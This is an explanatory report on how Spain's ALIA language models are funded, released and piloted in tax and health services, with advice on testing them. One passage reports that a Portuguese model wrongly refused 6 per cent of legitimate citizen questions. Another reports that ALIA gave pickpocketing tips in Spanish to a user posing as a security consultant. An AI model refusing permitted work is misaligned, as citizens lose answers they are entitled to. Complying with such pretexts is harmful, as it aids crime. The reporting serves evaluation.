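# ALIA in Spanish public administration and health care: what was announced, what ran and how it is governed

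## What ALIA is and how a language model becomes a public service

On 20 January 2025 Spain's prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, announced the first models of ALIA, a family of open AI language models that the Spanish state pays for and gives away. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict which words come next, so it can write text. ALIA's models cover Spanish, Catalan, Basque, Galician and about thirty other European languages. Sánchez was speaking at HispanIA 2040, a government event in Madrid, where he also said the government meant to use the models in the Tax Agency, which collects Spain's state taxes, and in primary health care.

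According to La Moncloa's *Democracy is neither 'one euro, one vote', nor 'one tweet, one vote'* (2025), the account of the speech from the prime minister's office, work was "already underway" on two pilot projects. One was "an internal chatbot that will streamline the work of the Tax Agency" and improve its dealings with citizens. The other was an application for primary care that would use advanced data analysis to allow "an early and more accurate diagnosis of heart failure".

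These two promises have to be tested differently. A chatbot for tax staff succeeds if they work faster and answer the public at least as well as before. Earlier and more accurate diagnosis is a medical outcome, and showing it requires comparing diagnoses made with and without the tool. La Moncloa put both promises under the heading "ALIA goes live", but only a set of model files and a website went live that day.

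### Who makes ALIA, and with what money

The State Secretariat for Digitalisation and Artificial Intelligence (SEDIA), part of the Ministry for Digital Transformation, directs and funds ALIA. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center (BSC), a public research centre, coordinates the technical work and trains the models on its MareNostrum 5 supercomputer. *Case Study on ALIA* (2026), from the European Commission's Open Source Observatory (OSOR), puts the cost of the development phase at about €10 million. El Periódico de Ceuta's *Pedro Sánchez presenta ALIA, la inteligencia artificial estatal* gave a similar figure of €10.1 million for the initial investment.

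Most of the €10 million appears to be the €8.43 million that SEDIA granted BSC in August 2024. Boletín Oficial del Estado's *Resolución de 3 de junio de 2025* (2025) gives the details in BSC's agreement with four partner universities (the Basque Country, Santiago de Compostela, Alicante and Jaén), each with a budget of €1.4 million. The agreement covers text collections, the models, a framework for evaluating them, a secure platform for training them and a network of technical teams. It does not include running an assistant in a public office, so the €10 million cannot be used to work out the price of a finished service.

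The largest text model is ALIA-40B, with 40 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. According to its *ALIA-40b Model Card*, Barcelona Supercomputing Center (BSC) trained the model on 9.37 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in 35 European languages and computer code. In the first part of training, BSC doubled the share of Spanish and the co-official languages and halved the share of English and code. The family also includes smaller Salamandra models with 2 and 7 billion parameters.

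BSC releases the models under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute them, including commercially. A town hall or hospital therefore needs no permission to build on ALIA and does not have to tell anyone that it has. The training data carry a mixture of other licences. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, describes the models as verified (*ALIA is a pioneering initiative in the European Union*, 2025).

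### From a published model to a working assistant

BSC essentially publishes a very large file of numbers. Turning that file into usable answers for a tax official takes several more steps, and a project can stall at any of them.

The first job is instruction training. A base model only continues text. Given a taxpayer's question, it may well produce more questions, because lists of questions are common in the text it learned from. Developers turn it into an instructed model by training it further on example conversations. They then usually train it on pairs of answers in which one is marked as better, a stage called alignment. For the June 2026 version, Barcelona Supercomputing Center's *ALIA-40b-instruct-2606* reports about 714,000 conversations and 70,000 pairs. BSC generated many of the conversations with DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open model, and also used it to score the candidate answers.

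A model trained this way can write fluently and still fail to follow instructions. BSC asked the June version for output in the kind of fixed formats that office software reads. It got 62 out of 100 for JSON and 26 for XML under the benchmark's own scoring, and 18 and 4 when an AI judge marked the same tasks. Human raters gave it 86 out of 100 for following instructions in general, though on only 20 tasks. Deliberate attacks produced unsafe answers 4.5 per cent of the time on average.

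Next, someone has to host the model, which means running it on machines with enough fast memory. ALIA-40B stores each parameter as a 16-bit number, which takes 2 bytes, so the weights alone need:

- 40 billion parameters × 2 bytes = 80 GB
- 7 billion parameters × 2 bytes = 14 GB

The published files confirm this. Barcelona Supercomputing Center's *ALIA-40b* page lists the weights in 17 parts, the first of them 4.9 GB. The "7-billion" Salamandra has 7.8 billion parameters and needs closer to 15.5 GB. Each graphics processor in MareNostrum 5 has 64 GB, so the small model easily fits on one, but even there the large model needs at least two.

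The model needs memory beyond its weights, because while it writes it stores intermediate results for every token in the conversation. ALIA-40B's published dimensions imply about 0.2 MB per token. Ten officials using the model at the same time, each with 10,000 tokens of documents and chat, would add about 20 GB.

An office without such hardware can use a compressed copy. Outside developers made a set of these, *ALIA-40b-instruct-2601 GGUF*, with files ranging from about 40 GB down to 13.5 GB. Smaller files lose more fidelity. BSC strongly advises against Ollama, a popular program for running models, because it found incompatibilities that can seriously degrade the answers. BSC considers the easiest option to be a rented server from Hugging Face, the company whose site distributes the models. An office with tax files or patient records would first have to determine whether it may send those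 data there.

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) gives a hosted model access to documents it otherwise lacks, such as last month's tax circular. Engineers split the office's documents into passages and index them. When an official asks a question, a search program finds the passages closest to it in meaning and places them before the question in the model's input. The model then uses those passages to write its answer. RAG does not change the model's weights, so when a rule changes, the office can replace the relevant document without retraining the model.

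RAG fails when the search returns a repealed rule or misses an exception three pages later. The model may also mix what is in the passages with what it retained from training. Even so, scores for the first instructed version in Barcelona Supercomputing Center's *ALIA-40b-instruct Model Card* suggest that RAG is worth using. The model scored 52.5 per cent on questions from Basque public-service examinations, where it had to answer from its training and in one of its smaller languages. It scored 81.7 per cent on Spanish reading comprehension, where the answer is in the text. On school arithmetic problems in Spanish it scored only 29.2 per cent, which is a good reason to leave tax calculations to ordinary software.

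Function calling connects the model to that software. Developers give the model a list of functions and the information each one needs. In Barcelona Supercomputing Center's worked example, a user asks about the weather in Paris, and the model outputs the name of a weather function and the location. The surrounding program runs the function and returns the result to the model, which puts it into words. In a tax office, the function might look up the status of a return. If the taxpayer number is wrong, the answer will be wrong but look official, and if the function can alter records, the damage will remain after the conversation ends.

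ALIA offers function calling only in separate versions. BSC states that the June 2026 instructed model cannot call functions. The July 2026 function-calling model can, but BSC trained it for this mainly in English and has not yet aligned it. On a standard benchmark, it produced the right call in 55.8 per cent of simple cases in one part and 81.4 per cent in another. When it had to choose among several functions, it scored 90.5 per cent in the first part. An office that wants an aligned, Spanish-speaking assistant connected to its databases has to combine two models or do more training itself.

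An office can't learn from scores of this kind whether the assembled system works on its own cases. BSC's tests of the June version include no tax law or cardiology. To find out, staff have to put real questions to the assistant, compare its answers with those of experts, count the errors and time the work. Such a test is of little use if the developers choose the questions, or if nobody measured how long the work took before the assistant was introduced. Staff may also stop checking answers that are usually right. BSC tells users to keep the model out of critical applications until they have tested it extensively.

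Once the service runs regularly, somebody has to keep the documents current, pay for the machines and deal with complaints, all of which a trial can ignore. Somebody also has to repeat the tests whenever the model changes, and Barcelona Supercomputing Center's (BSC) *ALIA-40b-instruct-2601* had at least two successors, labelled 2605 and 2606, within about half a year. BSC supplies the June version "as-is", without any warranty of accuracy or fitness for production, and leaves the responsibility with whoever deploys it. The funding is also time-limited. OSOR gives the end of June 2026 as the close of ALIA's current phase, with the next one still under discussion.

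### Why the release dates matter

The ALIA-40B of January 2025 was a base model. BSC's model card opens with a warning that it had not undergone instruction tuning or alignment, and strongly recommends both before any use in production. The instructed version came on 17 December 2025, almost eleven months after Sánchez's speech. Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation presented it in *El Gobierno da un nuevo impulso a ALIA* (2025) as able to interact with a person, and compared its 40 billion parameters with the 7 billion of "the previous version". The comparison makes sense only if the ALIA model that people could talk to until then was the 7-billion-parameter Salamandra.

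| Date | Model | State |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Salamandra-7B-Instruct | Instructed, not aligned |
| January 2025 | ALIA-40B | Base model |
| By October 2025 | salamandra-7b-instruct-tools | Function calling, for invited testers only |
| December 2025 | ALIA-40B, first instructed version | Instructed, preliminary alignment |
| June 2026 | ALIA-40b-instruct-2606 | Instructed and aligned, no function calling |
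| July 2026 | ALIA-40b-fc-2607 | Function calling, no alignment stage |

The obvious candidate for a pilot before December 2025 is Salamandra-7B-Instruct, which the European Open Source AI Index's *Salamandra* entry dates to September 2024. It is small enough for modest hardware, but *Salamandra Technical Report* (Gonzalez-Agirre, Pàmies, Llop and colleagues, 2025) described the instructed models of that time as still unaligned with human preferences. There was also a function-calling variant, but according to *salamandra-7b-instruct-tools*, by Barcelona Supercomputing Center (BSC), it was restricted to people with permission to test it. On the test page, BSC told users not to enter health data or make high-stakes decisions with it.

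A well-equipped team could instead have trained the 40-billion-parameter base model itself or obtained an early copy from BSC. Gonzalez-Agirre and colleagues listed an instructed 40-billion model among their releases in February 2025, ten months before the ministry's announcement, and BSC used early instructed versions of that size to generate training data for the December model. A project in which BSC was a partner may therefore have had access to such models. An early prototype may also have run on a model from outside the family. The phrase "built on ALIA" in a 2025 statement does not establish which model was used, and the 7-billion and 40-billion models differ enough in size that results from one are weak evidence about the other.

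### The launch-day problems

The first press coverage was critical. González (2025), in *The Government Unveils ALIA, Its AI That Warns 'It Is Not Safe'*, reported on the day of the speech that the ALIA website lacked an https certificate, which encrypts traffic between a browser and a site. Visitors saw a warning that confidential information could be stolen. Browsers show a similar notice on any unencrypted site, so the warning was about the website, not the model's answers. The chatbot also failed on some queries and did not recognise Sánchez, and the release came several months late.

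González introduced ALIA as a system similar to ChatGPT, and by that standard it was bound to disappoint. But the report describes problems from a single day in January 2025. A missing certificate is quick to fix, and the report provides no evidence about the instructed models that followed.

### Stages of deployment

Official language about ALIA tends to run ahead of the work. The January announcement used "pilot" for projects that had begun, with no mention of any users. In December 2025 the ministry wrote that public and private bodies were already implementing ALIA and related models, and the occasion was a set of demonstration stands at a conference. Six stages keep such statements apart:

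- Announced: an official has said that the project exists or will exist.
- Prototype: the developers have a system that runs, and only they use it.
- Demonstrated: people outside the team have seen it work, usually on examples that the developers chose.
- Pilot: a limited group of real users does real work with it for a set period.
- Regular service: the office relies on it in ordinary work, and someone is responsible for its upkeep.
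- Results published: anyone can read how many people used it, on which cases, with what errors and compared with what.

A good pilot can produce results to publish before regular service begins, and a service can run for years without publishing any. On this scale, both projects of January 2025 started at the "announced" stage, whatever the speech called them. In June 2026, OSOR still described the tax tools as "being explored".

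## The Tax Agency assistant and the heart-failure application

### The tax chatbot

Little public information is available about the Tax Agency's chatbot. In January 2025 the government promised an internal assistant for the agency's own staff but did not specify a builder, model, start date or number of users. AESIA repeated the promise in nearly the same words and added none of these details.

Seventeen months later, OSOR interviewed SEDIA for its case study. By then the chatbot had become "advanced tools built on ALIA" for taxation and customs, which "are being explored" to improve internal work and help for taxpayers. OSOR counts this among ALIA's two flagship initiatives. SEDIA funds ALIA, so it would have had good reason to mention a working trial. A few lines earlier, OSOR writes in the present tense that ALIA powers assistants for town halls, so the weaker wording for tax probably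 reflects a real difference. The word "explored" could cover a prototype inside the agency, but probably not a pilot with real users.

The agency's own documents also suggest this. The most relevant is a strategy published under the agency's Spanish name. Agencia Tributaria's *Estrategia de Inteligencia Artificial* (2025), dated 1 December 2025, commits the agency to considering the shared resources that the digital ministry offers to state bodies, which "will" include the new family of language models for Spanish and the co-official languages. It does not name ALIA, but the description fits nothing else. The future tense is odd, because one of the agency's own pilots with these models had supposedly been under way since January.

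The plans for 2026 are no more specific. *Resolución de 11 de marzo de 2026* (Boletín Oficial del Estado, 2026) contains the guidelines for the agency's annual control plan. Their opening summary of help for taxpayers includes plans for a virtual assistant for non-residents' income tax and two "informers", one on vehicle registration tax and one on exports. All three are for the public, and the summary does not mention ALIA. On 11 June, less than three weeks before OSOR's case study came out, Agencia Tributaria (2026) updated its strategic plan for 2024–2027 without mentioning ALIA or an internal chatbot.

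That omission is somewhat significant because the June update does mention AI elsewhere. The agency wants AI tools that identify goods from scanner images, after Spain received more than 227 million items in low-value import declarations in 2025. It also has a new project to build a single database where tax inspectors can look up internal documents, case law and criteria for tax adjustments. A RAG assistant for inspectors would need a similar collection, but the agency describes the project only as a database.

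In May 2026, the Tax Agency invited bids for machine translation of its web pages into English and the co-official languages, with assisted translation into Basque (Boletín Oficial del Estado, *Anuncio de licitación*, 2026). The notice does not show that the agency uses ALIA. The contract's title names no model, and although the ALIA family includes dedicated translation models, the winning bidder could use others. Translating web pages is also a different service from a chatbot for staff.

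Web and news searches up to December 2026 found nothing about the tax project more recent than OSOR's case study, and a search for parliamentary answers found none about ALIA. These searches did not cover transparency requests, the state contracts portal or the agency's annual reports, so they could have missed a contract or a reply to a citizen. On the public evidence, the project is at the "announced" stage and has no published results.

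### The assistants the agency already had

Taxpayers who have chatted with the Tax Agency online have probably used an assistant older than ALIA. Agencia Tributaria's *Un nuevo modelo de atención al profesional tributario y al contribuyente* (2021), a set of slides for a meeting of economists that July, shows two virtual assistants in operation three and a half years before the first ALIA-40B came out. One answered questions about VAT and the other about SII, the system through which businesses send their VAT records to the agency online. According to the slides, both used artificial intelligence and let people phrase questions however they liked.

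The agency also had simpler tools alongside these two assistants that lead the user through a questionnaire. One works out in which country a sale or service is subject to VAT, and another whether a property deal falls under VAT or transfer tax. Users who still needed help could chat with an official or send a written question through a service called INFORMA+. The agency promoted the assistants partly by saying that everyone who asks the same question gets the same answer. A generative model does not guarantee that by itself, since small changes in a question's wording can change its answer. The slides also list tax officials among the intended users, so an assistant for staff would not be entirely new.

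Agencia Tributaria's *Informe de la inspección de los servicios para el análisis y evaluación* (2026), an internal audit from May 2026, reports a satisfactory outcome for 79.76 per cent of visits to the agency's public tools in 2025, against a target of 60 per cent. The figure covers the VAT, SII and income tax assistants together with eight informers, search tools and questionnaires. These are older services, so the figure is not a result for ALIA.

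It is also a weak measure of whether the answers were right. The agency counts a visit as satisfactory if the user clicks "yes" or "yes, but I want additional personalised information", or clicks nothing after receiving a complete answer. A user who believes a wrong answer and leaves is therefore counted as satisfied. In the 2021 version, users could get a written copy of the VAT assistant's answer after rating the tool positively, which gave them a reason to click "yes" whatever they thought of it.

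### What the AI strategy requires

The agency adopted its first AI strategy in 2024. Serrano Anton (2024), in *Reflexiones sobre la Estrategia de Inteligencia Artificial de la Agencia Tributaria*, called it a giant step but noted that it had caused some debate. The December 2025 version keeps the central requirements of the earlier text, Agencia Tributaria's *Estrategia IA*: the agency must put people first when it uses AI, systems must fit into its own infrastructure, and its IT department must supervise them. It adds that security and data protection experts advise each project team.

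The agency's IT department runs its systems and directs the technical side of every AI project. The strategy does not expressly forbid hosting a chatbot built on ALIA on a rented outside server, but running the model on the agency's own machines would fit the infrastructure rule far better, and the agency would then need the hardware. Systems from other public bodies must meet the same security and legal requirements as purchased ones. Since BSC gives no warranty, the agency itself would have to check that the model meets them.

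Agencia Tributaria attaches at least two firm commitments to the vague term "human-centred". The first is that no automated administrative act will rest solely on the output of an AI system, and that a person will always confirm or change what the system proposes. With an internal assistant, that person would be the official reading the answer, so the safeguard depends on how well the official checks it, and checking takes up some of the time the assistant should save. The second is to tell citizens and businesses when they are dealing directly with an AI system, unless it is obvious. This would matter if the project moved from helping staff to answering taxpayers, as OSOR's description allows.

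The strategy also describes a process that covers requirements, risk analysis, design, validation of results, regular use and monitoring. Each phase has to produce specified documents, and users are supposed to rate the system. So if the chatbot has gone through this process, the agency has validation results and could publish at least a summary. It should also have some estimate of the benefit, because the strategy allows spending on AI only where the agency expects lighter burdens for taxpayers, more revenue or savings elsewhere.

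### How to test a tax assistant

A fair test would use a random sample of questions that staff had received. Tax specialists would write the correct answer to each question, and the rule behind it, before seeing the assistant's. Other specialists would then mark the assistant's answers without knowing whether a person or a machine had written them.

They would need to mark the answer and its source separately. An assistant can give the right answer but cite a repealed rule, which suggests it was right by chance and may be wrong next time. It can also cite the right rule but misstate what it says, which is harder for a busy official to notice. Questions about recently changed rules should be scored separately, as should questions in Catalan, Basque and Galician, since language is the main reason for using ALIA.

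A random sample of 400 questions is enough to tell a good assistant from a mediocre one. If the assistant answers 90 per cent of them correctly, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points either way. The sample is too small to measure rare mistakes that cost a taxpayer a great deal, so testers would have to look for those deliberately.

The other promised benefit is saving staff time, and any estimate of it has to count the time spent checking answers and fixing mistakes. Suppose, with invented figures, that the assistant saves an official 5 minutes per question and that each error the official misses takes an hour to fix later. If the assistant adds one such error for every 12 questions, it saves no time overall.

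The agency already collects some figures for comparison. In the 2025 audit, Agencia Tributaria reports that staff answered 79.54 per cent of calls and 67.12 per cent of requested chats, and took 25 days on average to reply to written questions. The chat figure missed its 70 per cent target, which the agency attributed to high demand and the specialised staff that chats require. An assistant that helped officials answer questions outside their speciality might well improve the chat figure.

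But an improvement in 2026 would not show that the assistant had worked, because two other changes that year could affect the same figures. The agency is hiring staff solely for information and assistance, according to its control plan in the Boletín Oficial del Estado, and it is also introducing same-day appointments at its offices. To measure the assistant's effect, the agency would have to give it to some officials and not to others over the same period, ideally choosing them at random.

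### Cardiomentor

The heart-failure project is easier to trace because it has a name and known developers. In heart failure, the heart no longer pumps enough blood for the body's needs. Early signs such as breathlessness and tiredness have many other causes, so a family doctor can easily miss the condition. According to TECNALIA's *Cardiomentor* (2025), heart failure is the leading cause of hospital admission in Spain among people over 65, and the outlook depends largely on early diagnosis and well-adjusted treatment.

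TECNALIA, an applied research centre, developed Cardiomentor with BSC. The digital ministry coordinates the project, and the IMAS Foundation, which works to improve health care, has given technical support. The Spanish Society of Cardiology (SEC) validates the project and held a session on it at its October 2025 congress. The first phase covers heart failure. Julián Pérez-Villacastín, who heads the project at the SEC, said it could later cover atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, and ischaemic heart disease, in which the heart muscle gets too little blood.

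Official descriptions of its purpose have changed twice:

| Date | Source | Intended users | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | AESIA, reporting Sánchez's speech | Primary care | Earlier and more accurate diagnosis |
| October 2025 | TECNALIA | Doctors, including specialists who treat heart failure | Training tool and assistant |
| June 2026 | OSOR | Primary care professionals | Support for early detection |

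By the time of the congress, descriptions of the project mostly left out diagnosis. Pérez-Villacastín said the project aimed to improve clinical training and helped specialists understand the disease better. María Jesús Martín, a director in the ministry, spoke of giving doctors clinical information in plain language and of tasks such as summarising articles, organising notes and drafting reports. By June 2026, the description again included early detection, but not the earlier promise of greater accuracy.

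These accounts may describe the same product. A family doctor who knows more about heart failure will probably suspect it sooner, so a training tool could indirectly lead to earlier diagnosis. The accounts differ more on what data the product uses. Sánchez promised "advanced data analysis", which suggests a program that searches patients' records for people whom nobody had suspected of having heart failure. TECNALIA describes an assistant that draws on reliable medical sources with the help of expert cardiologists, and doesn't mention patient records. Such an assistant can help only once a doctor thinks to ask, and heart failure is often missed because the doctor doesn't suspect it.

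Nobody has said which ALIA model Cardiomentor uses. It is also unclear what "validated" means here. In medicine, it usually means that someone has compared a tool's output with confirmed diagnoses and published the error rates. TECNALIA gives no such figures, and Pérez-Villacastín described the society's contribution as knowledge and experience, so "validated" probably means that cardiologists reviewed the content. Such a review would be useful but not independent, because the society is a partner in the project.

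Neither TECNALIA's account nor OSOR's includes a trial, number of users, accuracy figure or health centre where doctors use the tool, and web and news searches found none. The searches did not cover PubMed (the main index of medical research), preprint servers or the websites of BSC, the SEC and the IMAS Foundation, any of which might hold a conference abstract or technical report. For now, Cardiomentor looks like a prototype. It may have reached "demonstrated" at the congress session, but TECNALIA does not make clear whether the audience saw it work.

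### How to test a heart-failure tool

The right test depends on which of the three purposes the developers choose. For a training tool, they could test doctors on written cases before and after using it, and compare their progress with that of colleagues who took an ordinary course. That would show whether doctors learn from the tool, but not whether patients get a diagnosis sooner.

The measures that matter for early detection are how many patients with heart failure the tool misses, how many healthy patients it flags, and how much sooner patients get a diagnosis. Counting the missed cases takes the most effort because doctors send only flagged patients for further tests, such as an ultrasound of the heart. Unless researchers also test a random sample of the patients the tool did not flag, they will undercount its misses and overestimate its accuracy.

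Screening produces many false alarms when few of the patients have the disease. In an invented example, which does not reflect Cardiomentor's actual performance, a health service screens 10,000 patients, of whom 200 (2 per cent) have undiagnosed heart failure. The tool flags 90 per cent of the patients who have it and wrongly flags 10 per cent of those who do not.

| Invented example | Has heart failure | Does not | Total |
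|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 980 | 1,160 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 8,820 | 8,840 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Only 180 of the 1,160 flagged patients are ill, or about 16 per cent. In general:

Share of flagged patients who are ill = (detection rate × share ill) ÷ (detection rate × share ill + false-alarm rate × share healthy)

The share of flagged patients who actually have heart failure is (0.90 × 0.02) ÷ (0.90 × 0.02 + 0.10 × 0.98) = 0.155. The health service would need capacity for 1,160 follow-up examinations, and more than five in six would find no heart failure. Doctors who see that many false alarms may start to ignore correct ones too.

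The same tool's alerts would be correct much more often in a group where heart failure is more common. If doctors used it only for people who came in short of breath, and 20 per cent of those had heart failure, about 69 per cent of the flagged patients would have it. A published error rate is therefore of little use without a description of the patients it was measured on.

A single "accuracy" figure can be worse than no figure at all. In the example, the tool is right about 9,000 of the 10,000 patients, so its developers could truthfully advertise 90 per cent accuracy. A program that never flagged anyone would be 98 per cent accurate but miss all 200 cases.

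If Cardiomentor only answers doctors' questions, it will not flag patients, so an evaluation should count the errors of the doctors who use it. The fairest comparison would assign the tool to health centres at random and measure, in all of them, the time from a patient's first visit with symptoms to a confirmed diagnosis. It would also need to track hospital admissions, because a tool can lead to earlier diagnosis of many mild cases without preventing any admissions.

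## Other uses in ministries, regions and town halls

Officials have also described uses of ALIA in general office work, but rarely say which offices are involved. The fullest account is OSOR's case study of June 2026.

Its largest item is GobTechLab, a government initiative that helps public bodies work out where generative AI would be useful. In June it was "identifying and testing" about 19 uses, which OSOR does not list. Some may still be only ideas, so 19 is an upper limit on the number of working systems. It is unclear whether all of them use ALIA.

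OSOR makes a firmer claim about town halls, stating that ALIA "powers" assistants that guide residents through procedures, answer routine questions, help staff draft documents and put official jargon into clearer language. An assistant that residents use would be at least a pilot, and anyone could try it. But OSOR doesn't name any towns, so nobody can check the claim, and "announced" is the safest label.

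The ALIA family includes dedicated models for document classification and translation, both published in 2025. A multilingual RoBERTa model classifies text, so an office could use it to send incoming letters to the right department. SalamandraTA-7B translates between Spain's official languages and those of the EU. These tasks are easier to check than a chatbot's answers because staff can see, for example, whether a letter reached the right department. ALIA might well prove useful for these tasks first, but officials have not named an office that uses either model.

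| Use | Date of the description | Model | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 19 GobTechLab uses | June 2026 | Not stated | Announced, some perhaps prototypes |
| Town-hall assistants, including plainer language | June 2026 | ALIA, version not stated | Announced |
| Document classification | December 2025 | Multilingual RoBERTa | Model published, no known service |
| Translation | December 2025 | SalamandraTA-7B | Model published, no known service |
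| Six demonstrators | December 2025 | ALIA or other ILENIA models | Demonstrated |

### The December 2025 demonstrators

The six demonstrators progressed furthest and were shown to about a hundred people at a conference on 17 December 2025, the day the instruction-tuned ALIA-40B was released. Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation named four of their fields: legal work, services for citizens, emergency management and news verification. It described the six organisations only as public and private bodies, so some may have no connection to public administration.

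Some of the demonstration projects may not have used ALIA. The ministry wrote that the projects used ALIA "and other models" from ILENIA, a related language technology programme. The instruction-tuned 40-billion-parameter model was only hours old, so the teams had probably built their systems on something earlier. The ministry also said the projects had a positive effect on decisions and public services, but gave no figures.

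A panel on the same day presented AI projects "already in operation" in public bodies. The speakers came from the Defence Staff's AI centre, the justice administration, Andalusia's digital agency and the town hall of Avilés. The ministry did not say that any of these bodies ran ALIA. Andalusia's best-known assistant, JuntaGPT, uses a Google model.

### The claim that administrations already apply ALIA

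In March 2026 the Ministry for Digital Transformation and the Public Service wrote in *More than 1,000 people collaborate in the challenge to align ALIA* (2026) that businesses and public administrations were already applying ALIA. María González Veracruz, the secretary of state in charge of the project, added that they were using it "to improve people's lives". Neither statement included the name of an administration.

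The weaker claim, that public bodies are "applying" ALIA, may be true. Public bodies took part in the December demonstrations, and the word could mean no more than that. Others may be using the models without the ministry's knowledge, since the licence doesn't require them to tell anyone. But no named example supports the claim that ALIA is improving people's lives, which would require a service that people use. The instructed ALIA-40B had been out for only 11 weeks, and neither the tax project nor Cardiomentor had any known users.

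The event where officials made the claim did let the public test ALIA. In an online contest, 974 people made 29,404 attempts to get bad answers from the instruction-tuned model, in categories that included legal, medical and financial advice. They also wrote 1,780 better answers for training it. The ministry did not report how many attempts succeeded, which would have been the most useful figure for an office considering the model.

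Other administrations have named AI projects, but there is no public sign that they use ALIA. El Español's *El Concello de Vigo desarrollará una IA propia para agilizar los trámites* (2026) reported in November that Vigo's town hall was about to invite bids for equipment to run its own AI tools. The tools would automate office tasks, draft reports and help manage case files.

The Valencian regional government has announced a system that rewrites dense administrative texts in clear language. Staff can compare, change or approve each draft before publication. TIC's en la Web's *La Generalitat usa IA para simplificar trámites* (2026), a blog post, argues that with hundreds of procedures waiting, staff will end up approving drafts with a click instead of reviewing them properly. The post draws on work with private clients and has no data from Valencia. Still, a hurried reviewer could approve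 a draft that shortens "ten working days" to "ten days", which reads better but gives the wrong deadline.

### Can Salamandra simplify official texts?

Moreno, Sanchez-Gomez and colleagues tested an ALIA model, Salamandra-7B, while preparing for a competition in plain-language rewriting (*HULAT-UC3M @ CLEARS2025 Subtask 1*, 2025). The organisers supplied 2,400 texts from Madrid, Alicante and other municipalities, each with a simpler version written by experts. The team tried Salamandra-7B and RigoChat-7B, another model adapted to Spanish, on 150 of the texts.

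They used three sets of instructions and two automatic scores. The similarity score measures how close the output is to the experts' version, with a maximum of 1. The readability score runs from 0 to 100 and depends on word and sentence length.

| Instructions | Salamandra similarity | RigoChat similarity | Salamandra readability | RigoChat readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the text, then rewrite it | 0.69 | 0.81 | 74.6 | 76.8 |
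| Cut and rewrite in one step | 0.49 | 0.85 | 72.0 | 81.9 |
| Identify the type of text, then rewrite it | 0.50 | 0.80 | 83.2 | 84.8 |

Salamandra did worse than RigoChat every time. Its sentences were often nearly as simple, but they were much less similar to the experts' versions, and its similarity score depended more on the instructions. The team entered RigoChat in the competition, where it came first for similarity and fourth for readability on 607 new texts.

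A low similarity score can mean that the model dropped a fact, invented one or just chose different words. The experts' versions were also inconsistent. One turned a short invitation to equality workshops into a full programme with dates and libraries, which no model could have produced from the original. Many of the texts were closer to local news than to administrative decisions, including one about a mayor's tribute to a footballer. Nobody asked residents whether they understood the results.

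So the experiment doesn't show whether Salamandra could safely explain a fine. It suggests that an office looking for a small model for plain Spanish in 2025 should have tried RigoChat first. Trying both would not have been expensive, since the whole experiment ran on one graphics processor with 23 GB of memory.

### Can a locally run model replace a commercial chatbot?

*Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable* (Branco, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) reports a more ambitious test in Portugal. The team built a rival to the assistant on the state portal, gov.pt. A large technology company provides that assistant, which covers more than 2,300 public services. The team copied about 2,300 pages from the portal and gave them to open models through RAG. They wrote 146 questions, added a wordier version of each, and had a language model score every answer from 0 to 5 by its similarity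 to a correct one.

| System | Direct questions | Wordy questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gervásio 70B with RAG | 4.14 | 3.97 |
| gov.pt assistant | 4.02 | 4.01 |
| Gervásio 70B without RAG | 3.53 | 3.55 |
| Qwen 32B without RAG | 3.31 | 3.10 |
| Mistral 24B without RAG | 3.25 | 3.24 |
| Gervásio 8B with RAG | 2.84 | 2.70 |
| Gervásio 8B without RAG | 2.56 | 2.48 |

Gervásio is a family of models trained further on Portuguese, and the largest roughly matched the commercial assistant. Branco and colleagues class it as small, but at 70 billion parameters it is nearly twice the size of ALIA-40B. The 8-billion-parameter model, which is close to Salamandra-7B in size, did far worse. Even with RAG over the portal's pages, it scored lower than the 70-billion-parameter model did without RAG.

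The judge, Llama 3.3 70B, was also the model from which the team had trained the winner, so it may have favoured answers worded like its own. The winner's lead of 0.12 on direct questions is too small to mean much anyway. The winner also refused 6 per cent of legitimate questions because it wrongly classed them as unrelated to public services, which is safer than inventing answers but still leaves citizens without one.

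The 70-billion-parameter model was also slow. On a machine with ten graphics processors, two copies of it served 100 simultaneous users and returned 95 per cent of short answers within 30 seconds. With 500 users, that time rose to 89 seconds. The corresponding times for the 8-billion-parameter model were 1.5 seconds with 100 users and 15 seconds with 500. An office therefore has to choose between the larger model's better answers and the smaller model's faster ones, or buy more machines.

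Branco and colleagues tested no ALIA model. They ran the 24- and 32-billion-parameter models only without RAG, so there is no score for a model of roughly ALIA-40B's size in the set-up an office would use.

*A Sovereign Conversational Assistant Powered by ALIA and Mistral* (Carmona-Martínez, Jara and Asín, 2026) compares two models in a retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) assistant for a heritage site. One is the January 2026 version of the instruction-tuned ALIA-40B, and the other is Mistral Small, a French model with 24 billion parameters. Each model was given every question five times. Mistral passed all 155 runs and ALIA passed 129 (18 of 25 as an assistant for technical staff and 111 of 130 as a guide for visitors).

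ALIA passed 89 of 90 runs on ordinary visitor questions about history, tickets, opening hours and restrictions. That is encouraging for a town hall, where most questions are of this kind. It described sensor data badly, exaggerating trends and inventing values even though ordinary software had already calculated the statistics.

The failures in Spanish are more worrying. One question was about an underground chamber that does not exist, and the search returned two sources in English. ALIA then answered in English all ten times, despite instructions to use Spanish. A user posing as a security consultant asked about blind spots where thieves might operate. ALIA refused every time in English, but in Spanish it failed eight times out of ten and gave tips on pickpocketing.

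The researchers suspect that mixing languages makes the model follow its instructions less reliably, since it had refused to write malware in a test entirely in Spanish. If they are right, this matters for bilingual regions, where offices mix languages all day. The tests covered only Spanish and English, so it is unknown whether mixing Catalan and Spanish would cause the same problem.

Mistral was also the main judge, so it scored its own answers, and two of the three researchers work only for Libelium, the company developing the assistant. Neither fact accounts for the answers in the wrong language, which a separate program detected. BSC has since released newer versions of ALIA, which may do better. An office should run the same tests before opening an assistant to the public.

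### The choice an office faces

An office that runs ALIA or any other open model on its own machines does not have to send residents' files to an outside company. ALIA's supporters usually start with this control of data, which is a good argument against a commercial chatbot but not against other open models. Andalusia, for example, kept control of its data without ALIA. Williamson reports in *Andalucia unveils AI revolution to slash bureaucracy* that the region introduced JuntaGPT on its own supercomputer, Hércules, using Google's Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters.

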